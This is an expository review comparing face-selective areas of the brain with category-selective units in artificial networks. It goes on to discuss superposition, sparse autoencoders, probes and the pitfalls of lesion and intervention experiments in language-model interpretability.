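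The network performed both tasks well by separating them. Its early layers served both, while its later layers had some parts that mattered mainly for faces and others that mattered mainly for objects. Nothing in its design encouraged this separation. In the MIT News article *An optimized solution for face recognition*, Kanwisher said that the brain has a separate system for faces "because that is what an optimized solution looks like".

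*The Invariance Hypothesis Implies Domain-Specific Regions in Visual Cortex* lists three influences on the ventral visual pathway that are useful for comparing the explanations: the task it has to perform, the limits set by anatomy and physiology, and the statistics of what a person sees. Dobs and colleagues emphasise the task. Telling people apart requires different features from telling a shoe from a bottle, so a network that must do both divides its resources. Prince and colleagues emphasise the statistics. Faces look distinctive among natural images, so any system that learns to tell images apart will devote some units to them.

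The explanations lead to different predictions about recognising individuals. Prince and colleagues report that Dobs's group found networks trained only to categorise objects were poor at telling faces apart, which suggests that the brain needs some pressure to identify people. Prince and colleagues predict that a contrastive network would learn to tell faces apart without labels if its training pictures included many different people as well as many objects, but they had not tested this. The clearest experiment would train two copies of the same network on the same mixture of faces and objects, one with a contrastive goal and the other with labels for both tasks. It would then compare how well each identified new people. The two groups' networks differ in design and training pictures as well as goals, so the results can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

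The contrastive account also predicts that losing the face units should impair recognition of other categories in proportion to how strongly they activate those units, with dog breeds badly affected. A system that had separated faces from objects should lose much less of its ability to recognize dogs. Naming dog breeds would therefore be an especially informative test, but nobody formally tested this in Wada and Yamamoto's patient. F.B.'s normal performance with unfamiliar objects fits a separate system for faces, but it would also fit the contrastive account if those objects barely activated her face units.

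Brain recordings do not settle the matter either. Prince and colleagues cite three studies, including Vinken's work on macaque face cells, in which networks trained on varied pictures matched face-selective neurons better than networks trained only on faces. Two of the three found this when the test pictures were all faces, which answers part of the objection to Prince and colleagues' own test. But *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* trained networks only to reproduce the responses of particular brain regions, and the network fitted to the FFA identified faces better than those fitted to other regions. The FFA's code therefore seems well suited to identifying people, though this does not show whether a need to identify people produced it.

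The accounts also differ on which categories should have their own areas. In the abstract of a seminar talk listed on World Wide, Dobs reports that networks trained to recognise objects and either cars or kinds of food separated the two tasks less than networks trained on objects and faces did. Dobs takes this to match the brain, which apparently has no specialised areas for food or cars. But van Dyck and colleagues found a food-related component in the FFA, and earlier work had found one elsewhere in the ventral pathway, so the match for food is doubtful.

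Kanwisher's own laboratory has since found support for the statistical explanation. In *Testing the Possible Origins of Category Selectivity in the Brain*, Zheng, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024) trained contrastive networks on pictures chosen to reflect what people see in daily life. They broke the networks' responses into components and found one each for places, faces and food. These correlated at 0.5 to 0.6 with the matching components of human brain scans. A network trained on greyscale pictures largely kept the face and place components but not the food component. A network trained on objects cut out of their backgrounds did not develop robust selectivity for any of the three, although it categorised pictures about as well as the original networks.

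The last result suggests that successful recognition does not automatically produce selectivity. It also shows that selectivity depends heavily on the training images, which researchers can control for a network but hardly at all for a child. The two explanations are compatible in principle. Ordinary visual experience might be enough to produce units that respond more strongly to faces, and the need to identify hundreds of people might then separate those units further from the rest.

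Networks trained to recognise both faces and objects may also help to explain why face areas respond to some objects. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, found human-like pareidolia in such networks and suggested that people see faces in objects because the visual system has to recognise both. This suggests that some of the FFA's responses to non-faces could be a side effect of using one system for both tasks.

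### Why selective units lie together

Nothing in the networks of Prince and of Dobs corresponds to an area of cortex, because the units in a layer such as fc6 have no positions. Shuffling the units along with their connections would not change the network's behavior. Selectivity and selective deficits therefore do not require the units to lie together, and the clustering of face cells in the brain needs a separate explanation.

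*Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* describes networks that Margalit and colleagues (2024) built by assigning each unit a position within its layer before training. The networks learn from unlabelled photographs with a contrastive objective, and training also encourages neighbouring units to respond alike. Units that prefer faces and units that prefer scenes emerge in these networks too, and the pressure towards similar neighbours groups them into patches.

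Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, took a network already trained on images and spread its representation smoothly over a flat sheet, using the same kind of self-organising map as Cowell and Cottrell's model. The sheet developed regions selective for faces and for scenes. On a larger scale, animals were separate from objects and big objects from small ones, as in the human brain. The resulting map is close to what Haxby meant by a map of visual form, and it shows that such a map can contain face areas without anyone designing them. It also fits the gradual fall in selectivity that Aparicio and colleagues measured around a macaque face patch.

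A smooth map might have advantages of its own. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* dropped the usual rule that a filter is identical at every position in the picture, a rule that prevents ordinary convolutional networks from forming maps. The new networks developed smooth maps of edge orientation and of category, and used little energy. They were also better than control networks at predicting where in a picture people recognise objects most easily. If clustering exists to save energy, the existence of a face area is weak evidence that its cells work as a module.

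These models build in a preference for smoothness, or a learning rule that produces it, so their clusters are less surprising than their selectivity. They show that a network with a general-purpose learning goal can develop both selectivity and clustering.

### Where the networks fall short

Janini and Cichy (2025), in *Brain-Aligned Category-Selective Features from Contrastive Learning*, tested a contrastive network much more broadly. They collected 5,152 pictures from 40 conditions in published experiments on the FFA and the parahippocampal place area, scanned 16 people viewing the pictures, and showed the same pictures to the network. Across the 40 conditions, the average response of the network's face units correlated at 0.75 with that of the human FFA. The corresponding correlation for scenes was 0.92.

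The network reproduced several of the FFA's known preferences, including animals over objects, curved shapes over angular ones, and face-like objects over other objects. But its face units, unlike the human FFA, did not prefer cartoon faces to objects. The network had apparently learned to rely on texture or shading to detect faces, which people can recognize from outlines alone. Its scene units also failed to distinguish an intact empty room from one with its surfaces rearranged.

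The most basic failure was the network's sensitivity to picture size. Janini and Cichy showed faces, objects and scenes at two sizes, one about three times as wide as the other. Category affected the response more than size did in the human areas, but size mattered more in the network, even though it had been trained on pictures of many sizes. A unit whose response depends more on a picture's size than on its content is a poor model of a face area, however well it does on a standard localiser with pictures of one size. Standard image networks also lack the code switch that Shi and colleagues found in macaque face cells, so they can at best describe one phase of the brain's response.

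People also have language, which these networks lack. Lu and Wang (2025), in *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks*, took a network trained to classify photographs and trained it further to describe each picture with numbers that reflect the meaning of words. They compared a late layer of the network before and after the further training.

| Units selective for | Vision only | With language training |
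|---|---|---|
| Faces | 2.01% | 7.01% |
| Bodies | 1.27% | 5.34% |
| Places | 0.80% | 3.09% |
| Words | 1.23% | 6.32% |

Language training roughly quadrupled the total share of selective units, from 5.3% to 21.8%, but weakened their preferences. The units were also spread more evenly across the image positions the layer covers. CLIP, a widely used network trained on images and their captions, showed the same differences from the vision-only network. Lu and Wang interpret these changes as a shift towards a more distributed code.

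The network with language training has more face-selective units than the vision-only network, but their preferences are weaker, so whether it looks more specialised depends on which of the two is measured. Part of the change may have come from additional training rather than from language, unless the vision-only network received the same amount. Lu and Wang did not remove any units, so it is unknown whether the language-trained network depends on more units than before to recognise a face, or whether more units merely carry the information.

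## Monosemantic features and distributed codes in artificial networks

A unit in a network is monosemantic if it responds to one interpretable property and polysemantic if it responds to several. A single unit in a language model, for example, might respond to legal phrases, Korean text and strings of DNA. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) notes that many units in the early layers of an image network respond to one clear property, such as a curve, but that such units seem rare in large language models.

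Many researchers therefore study directions instead of units. If a layer has 1,000 units, its activity at any moment is a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions, and a feature is a direction in that space. A feature can have a single meaning even if none of the units that carry it does. The axis code for face cells also uses directions, but in a space of faces, not a space of neural activity.

### Three features in two units

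In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units. In the invented example below, two units carry three features (rain, music and money) along directions 120 degrees apart. The units' activity can be negative, as in the hidden layer of Elhage and colleagues' model.

| Active features | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Rain readout | Music readout | Money readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
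| Music | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Money | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Rain and music | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To read out music, the next layer multiplies each unit's activity by that unit's value in the music row and adds the results. When only music is active, this gives (−0.5 × −0.5) + (0.87 × 0.87), which is 1 apart from rounding. The readouts for rain and money are both −0.5, and the next layer turns negative values into zero, so only music remains active.

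Unit 1 responds to all three features and unit 2 to two of them, so both units are polysemantic. Each feature still has its own direction, so the next layer can recover it perfectly when it occurs alone. The features are monosemantic, but the code that carries them is distributed over both units.

Features interfere with each other when they occur together. When rain and music are both active, each of their readouts falls to one half. When all three features are active, the signals cancel, leaving the same activity as when none is active.

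If three features are each active on 5% of inputs, independently of one another, two or more are active together on only 0.7% of inputs, compared with 50% if each is active half the time. Packing in extra features therefore helps only when features are rarely active.

Elhage and colleagues tested this by training small networks to compress a list of features **x** into fewer units **h** and then reconstruct it as **x′**:

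**h** = W**x**

**x′** = ReLU(Wᵀ**h** + **b**)

Each column of W is one feature's direction, **b** is a list of constants, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training minimised the squared error for each feature, weighted by the feature's importance. With five features in two dimensions, when several features were often present at once, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not represent the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. For three equally important and equally rare features, the best arrangement is the triangle in the example.

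Networks without the ReLU step never used superposition, because nothing removed the interference. Layers with many units have room for far more features, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks. The degree of superposition also depends on training. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found in similar toy models that weight decay, a penalty on large connections, is a good way to change it.

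Elhage and colleagues relate superposition to population codes in neuroscience. They do not discuss the fusiform face area, but their model suggests that a weak response, such as the area's response to a shoe, can be a by-product for one purpose and part of the code for another. Unit 1 responds to rain at 1 and to music at −0.5. The response to music is interference for a later stage that detects rain, but it supplies a quarter of the signal (0.25 of the total of 1) for a stage that detects music.

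### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

In a real language model nobody knows the directions in advance. To look for them, researchers record the activity of one layer on a large amount of text and train a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network, to reconstruct it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write its two steps as

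**f** = σ(W_enc **x** + **b**_enc)

**x̂** = W_dec **f** + **b**_dec

Here **x** is the layer's activity and **x̂** is the reconstruction. The list **f** contains the autoencoder's own units, called latents, which usually far outnumber the units in the layer. The function σ keeps the latents from going negative and sets most of them to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the layer's activity, and these directions are the candidate features. Leaving out an extra term that some designs need, training minimises

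L = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λS(**f**)

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises codes that use many latents or large values, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose an autoencoder has already found the three directions in the example, and the layer's activity is (1, 0). Because the three directions add up to zero, several codes reconstruct this activity perfectly, including rain at 1 with the others at 0, and rain at 1.5 with music and money at 0.5. If S is the sum of the latents and λ is 0.1, the penalties for these two codes are 0.1 and 0.25, so training favours the code in which only rain is active.

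The penalty also shrinks the code's values slightly. Rain at 0.95 has an error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.095, for a total of 0.0975, which is lower than the total for the exact code. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes several designs that deal with this shrinkage. One of them, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the largest latents.

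The method became popular after *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), in which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to a small language model. Early studies found latents for DNA sequences and legal terms. Templeton and colleagues later scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues to GPT-4. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough autoencoder might find the network's "true features". But they found that a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three in a larger autoencoder, with one responding to letters, one to digits and one to encoded text.

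### Whether the features are canonical

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete and its features cannot be divided further. To test completeness, they trained autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 latents on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, then inserted latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Latents that pointed in a new direction tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had missed some information. Latents that resembled existing ones made the reconstruction worse, because the same information was now counted twice.

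This is compatible with expecting only the largest autoencoders to be complete, but the evidence on indivisibility is more damaging. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions the first had learned and found that many were combinations of other directions. For example, a latent for Einstein broke down into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

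The sparsity penalty encourages an autoencoder to combine features into single latents. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active for every picture. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, with only one active. The larger autoencoder's code is sparser but gives no new information about the network.

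| Question about the picture | Latents needed with six | Latents needed with nine |
|---|---|---|
| Is it blue? | 1 | 3 |
| Is it a blue square? | 2 | 1 |

Whether the code for an object is sparse therefore depends on what one asks about. With nine latents, one is enough to signal a blue square, but blueness is spread over three. With six, one is enough to signal blueness, but a blue square takes more than one. Reddy and Kanwisher made the same point about neurons. The Einstein result shows this in a real network. A researcher who asks only about Einstein finds one dedicated latent, while one who asks about scientists finds that many latents are involved, including that one.

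### Known features and random baselines

A harder test is whether an autoencoder can recover features that researchers planted. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activity from 3,200 features packed into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as in real models. Four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in this activity, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so the failure depends on both the autoencoder's design and the data.

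Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. A flexible enough sum of scene units could similarly reproduce the responses of a face area.

Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values. They trained both on the activity of Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model.

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Directions kept near a random start |
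|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from the latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing a fact without side effects | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison is less damaging than it looks because the restricted directions were not entirely random. Each could turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to its starting point (0 is perpendicular and 1 is identical). When the researchers fixed the directions completely, reconstruction fell to 0.58, and editing scores fell from between 0.72 and 0.74 to between 0.57 and 0.62. Training therefore does find something useful. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict on the method.

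In a related control, Lamsiyah and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on language models with random weights sometimes scored about as well on interpretability as those trained on real ones. Untrained image networks also contain units that appear to prefer faces, but this preference disappears with new pictures. A feature that looks meaningful on one test may therefore have little to do with what the network has learned.

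### Comparison with simple probes

Even if autoencoders do not find canonical features, their latents could still be useful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether an athlete played basketball. They trained some probes on the activity of a language model and others on the latents of an autoencoder, and asked whether adding the autoencoder probes to a set of ordinary ones improved results.

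In standard conditions, the autoencoder probe looked like the best choice on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding it to the set of methods to choose from slightly lowered average performance on new examples. It gave no consistent advantage when there were few examples, when one answer was much more common than the others, or when some labels were wrong. When the test data differed from the training data, for example by being in another language, autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression, one of the simplest methods.

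Autoencoders have also been disappointing as a way to control models. In one benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, researchers tried to make a model answer in a chosen language. Adding a difference between average activities scored 84.5, while the equivalent method using autoencoder latents scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team that, according to its title, reports negative results and a decision to give this research lower priority.

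Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, defend the search for sparse features but not the way autoencoders carry it out. They point out that a network can represent features as directions that a linear probe can't recover. In the triangle, for example, when rain and music are both active at 1, a linear readout gives one half for each. But if at most two features can be active and none can be negative, the activity (0.5, 0.87) can only come from rain at 1 and music at 1, so a decoder that uses these constraints can recover both values.

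The difference grows with the number of features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that recovering 100 active features out of a million takes about 920 dimensions with a non-linear search and about 20,000 with a linear readout. A typical language model has a few thousand dimensions.

An autoencoder computes its latents in a single pass, which works poorly for combinations of features missing from its training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced this step with a new search for each input. The search recovered artificial features almost perfectly when given the correct directions, but barely helped when given directions that an autoencoder had learned. They concluded that the main difficulty is learning the directions.

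The fresh search, using directions learned by another method, beat ordinary probes on Pythia-70M, a small language model. On Gemma-2-2B it beat TopK autoencoders on all eight datasets, but that comparison does not show that it beats ordinary probes. Results for improved autoencoders are also mixed. Those in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beat earlier ones on a standard benchmark but did only marginally better on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets.

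The comparison with probes is somewhat unfair to autoencoders, because a probe needs labelled examples of a concept the researcher already has in mind, while an autoencoder can find features nobody thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues tested some uses of this kind, such as finding misleading patterns and wrong labels in a dataset, and got similar results with simpler methods. Their results weaken this defence of autoencoders but do not refute it, because they tested only a few such uses.

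### Whether single units are special

Superposition pushes features away from single units, but limits on connections and on negative outputs may push them back. Suppose two features lie along two units, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating the code by 45 degrees moves them to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The distance between them stays the same, so a linear decoder that can use both units works equally well. But a later stage now needs two connections instead of one to read each feature. If the units can pass on only positive values, the second feature becomes (0, 0.71), and the angle between the two features shrinks from 90 to 45 degrees.

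Elhage and colleagues say that a layer with such a rule has a privileged basis, meaning that the directions of its units differ from all others. There is then reason to expect features to line up with units, although they often don't. In a layer without such a rule, there is no reason to study single units.

In the conference abstract *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025), Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, including Kanwisher, looked for special axes in recordings from several brain systems and in image and sound networks. They found that the axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different designs and training goals, and between brains and networks. According to the abstract, codes aligned with these axes use fewer active neurons, need less wiring to later stages and generalise better.

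These findings count against the strongest form of Haxby's proposal, which is that the distinctions a population can make are more fundamental than the preferences of its neurons. If those preferences were arbitrary, we would not expect different brains and networks to share them. But the abstract gives no effect sizes, and an axis can be shared without having a single meaning.

*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* proposes that constraints such as the rule about positive values make some axes more useful than others. Biological importance could explain why brains have axes for faces and places, but the paper points out that artificial networks develop similar selectivity without information about what matters to people.

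For faces, the most direct evidence about single neurons comes from Higgins and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*. They trained a network called a β-VAE to compress pictures of faces into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the pictures from it. A penalty encouraged the numbers to vary independently, and many came to represent something a person could name, such as age or gender. Single neurons in a macaque face patch matched single numbers on this list better than they matched those of a hand-built face space like the one used for the axis code.

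This can be consistent with the finding that a face cell's axis mixes many features, because a mixture of eye spacing, skin texture and jaw shape in one description of faces may be close to a single number, such as age, in another. Whether a neuron counts as mixed or pure therefore depends on which variables are used to describe the faces. Shi and colleagues also found that the axes change after about 100 milliseconds, so a neuron that matches one property early in its response may match another later.

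A population can also keep variables apart without devoting single neurons to them. In *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, Lindsey and Issa describe codes in which an object's identity varies along one set of directions and other properties of the image vary along directions perpendicular to those. A later stage could then read identity without interference, even if every neuron responded to both identity and the other properties.

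### What a probe can find after a feature is removed

In the triangle, the direction for rain happens to lie along unit 1, so silencing that unit removes the rain feature. Rain then produces no activity, music sets unit 2 to 0.87, and money sets it to −0.87. The network's readout for rain is always zero. But if exactly one feature is present at a time, an experimenter can train a new probe on unit 2 that identifies rain perfectly, because only rain leaves that unit at zero.

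The probe succeeds even though the network can no longer detect rain. The same caution applies to Haxby's decoding of a category without the voxels that responded most strongly to it, because a later stage might need new connections to use the remaining information.

Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues (2024) found that part of a language model's activity varied with a concept but had no connection to the output. A probe could read the concept from that part, regardless of what happened to the parts the model did use. Makelov and colleagues did not remove a feature and then train a probe, but their result shows how such a test could mislead.

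Their main finding was that an intervention can mislead in the same way. Suppose unit D is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but has no effect on the output. Unit S normally stays at 0 but would affect the output if it changed. The values of (D, S) are then (−1, 0) for an input without the concept and (1, 0) for an input with it. A researcher copies activity from the second input to the first, but only along the diagonal direction that gives both units equal weight. The result is (0, 1). Unit S is now active and the model's answer changes, so the diagonal seems to carry the concept, even though the model never uses this route in normal operation.

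The same doubt applies to electrical stimulation of the brain. Stimulating a face patch changed how monkeys judged objects that do not normally activate the patch, but the current may have activated a pathway that ordinary vision does not use.

Korznikov and colleagues provide further evidence that readable information is easy to find. In one of their controls, a random pattern of connections determined what each latent responded to. The single best latent for a concept still identified it with 65% accuracy, compared with 70% for an ordinary autoencoder and 50% for guessing. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any given concept by chance.

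### What a selective deficit can hide

The triangle also produces a double dissociation. The table shows how strongly the network reads out each feature when it occurs alone.

| | Rain | Music | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 1 silenced | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Unit 2 silenced | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If a feature needs a readout of at least 0.5 to affect the output, silencing unit 1 eliminates the effect of rain but not of music or money, and silencing unit 2 does the reverse. Unit 1 therefore looks like a rain module, although it supplies a quarter of the signal for each of the other two features.

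Prince and colleagues found the same kind of overlap in their image network. Removing the face-selective units caused a selective deficit, but the deficit extended to seat belts and dog breeds. A researcher who had tested only human faces and scenes could have concluded that those units served only faces.

Some researchers test language models for such side effects directly. In a test used by Korznikov and colleagues, a researcher changes the latents for "Paris" so that the model gives Japan as the city's country. The edit counts as clean only if the model still gives French as the language spoken in Paris. This is like checking whether a patient who cannot recognise faces can still recognise cars and birds. It can reveal a shared function that a test of one ability would miss.

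Redundancy can also hide a feature's importance in language models. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that removing a feature the model uses may leave its answer unchanged if another route leads to the same answer.

The way researchers remove a feature matters too. If they replace a layer's activity with an edited reconstruction from an autoencoder, they also remove everything the autoencoder failed to capture, and the damage may have nothing to do with the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change to the original activity:

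**h′** = **h** + D(**z′** − **z**)

Here **h** is the original activity, D contains the autoencoder's directions, and **z** and **z′** are the latents before and after the edit. Neurologists cannot make a similar correction when a lesion extends beyond the face area. Editing the latents this way can still push the network into a state it would never reach on its own.

### Directions, places and voxels

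Khosla and Prince and their colleagues compare artificial networks with brains directly. The sparse autoencoder papers do not discuss the fusiform face area, so applying their findings to lesions and brain scans is an inference with several limits.

A researcher can remove the music direction from the example's two units without silencing either of them. A stroke, a drug or an electric current instead acts on a patch of cortical tissue and affects every feature that the neurons there help to carry. Removing a direction can affect other features too. When the music direction is removed, the readout for rain falls from 1 to 0.75 because the two directions are not perpendicular.

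A voxel pools the responses of many cells, so one that responds to both faces and shoes may contain cells that each respond to both, or separate cells for each. Only the first arrangement resembles a polysemantic unit, and an autoencoder trained on voxels could not reliably distinguish the two. Recordings from single neurons, such as those from macaque face patches, are a better basis for comparison with units in artificial networks.

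A population code need not involve superposition. Chang and Tsao described faces with 50 numbers and recorded from 205 cells. With more cells than features, each feature could have had a direction perpendicular to all the others. The cortex may represent many more features than those 50, but Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition only in small artificial networks.

Sparse autoencoders also assume that a feature keeps the same direction. This assumption is reasonable for one layer of a trained network, whose connections do not change while it processes an input. The code in face cells changes within a fraction of a second, so an autoencoder trained on their activity averaged over the whole response would blend the early code with the late one.
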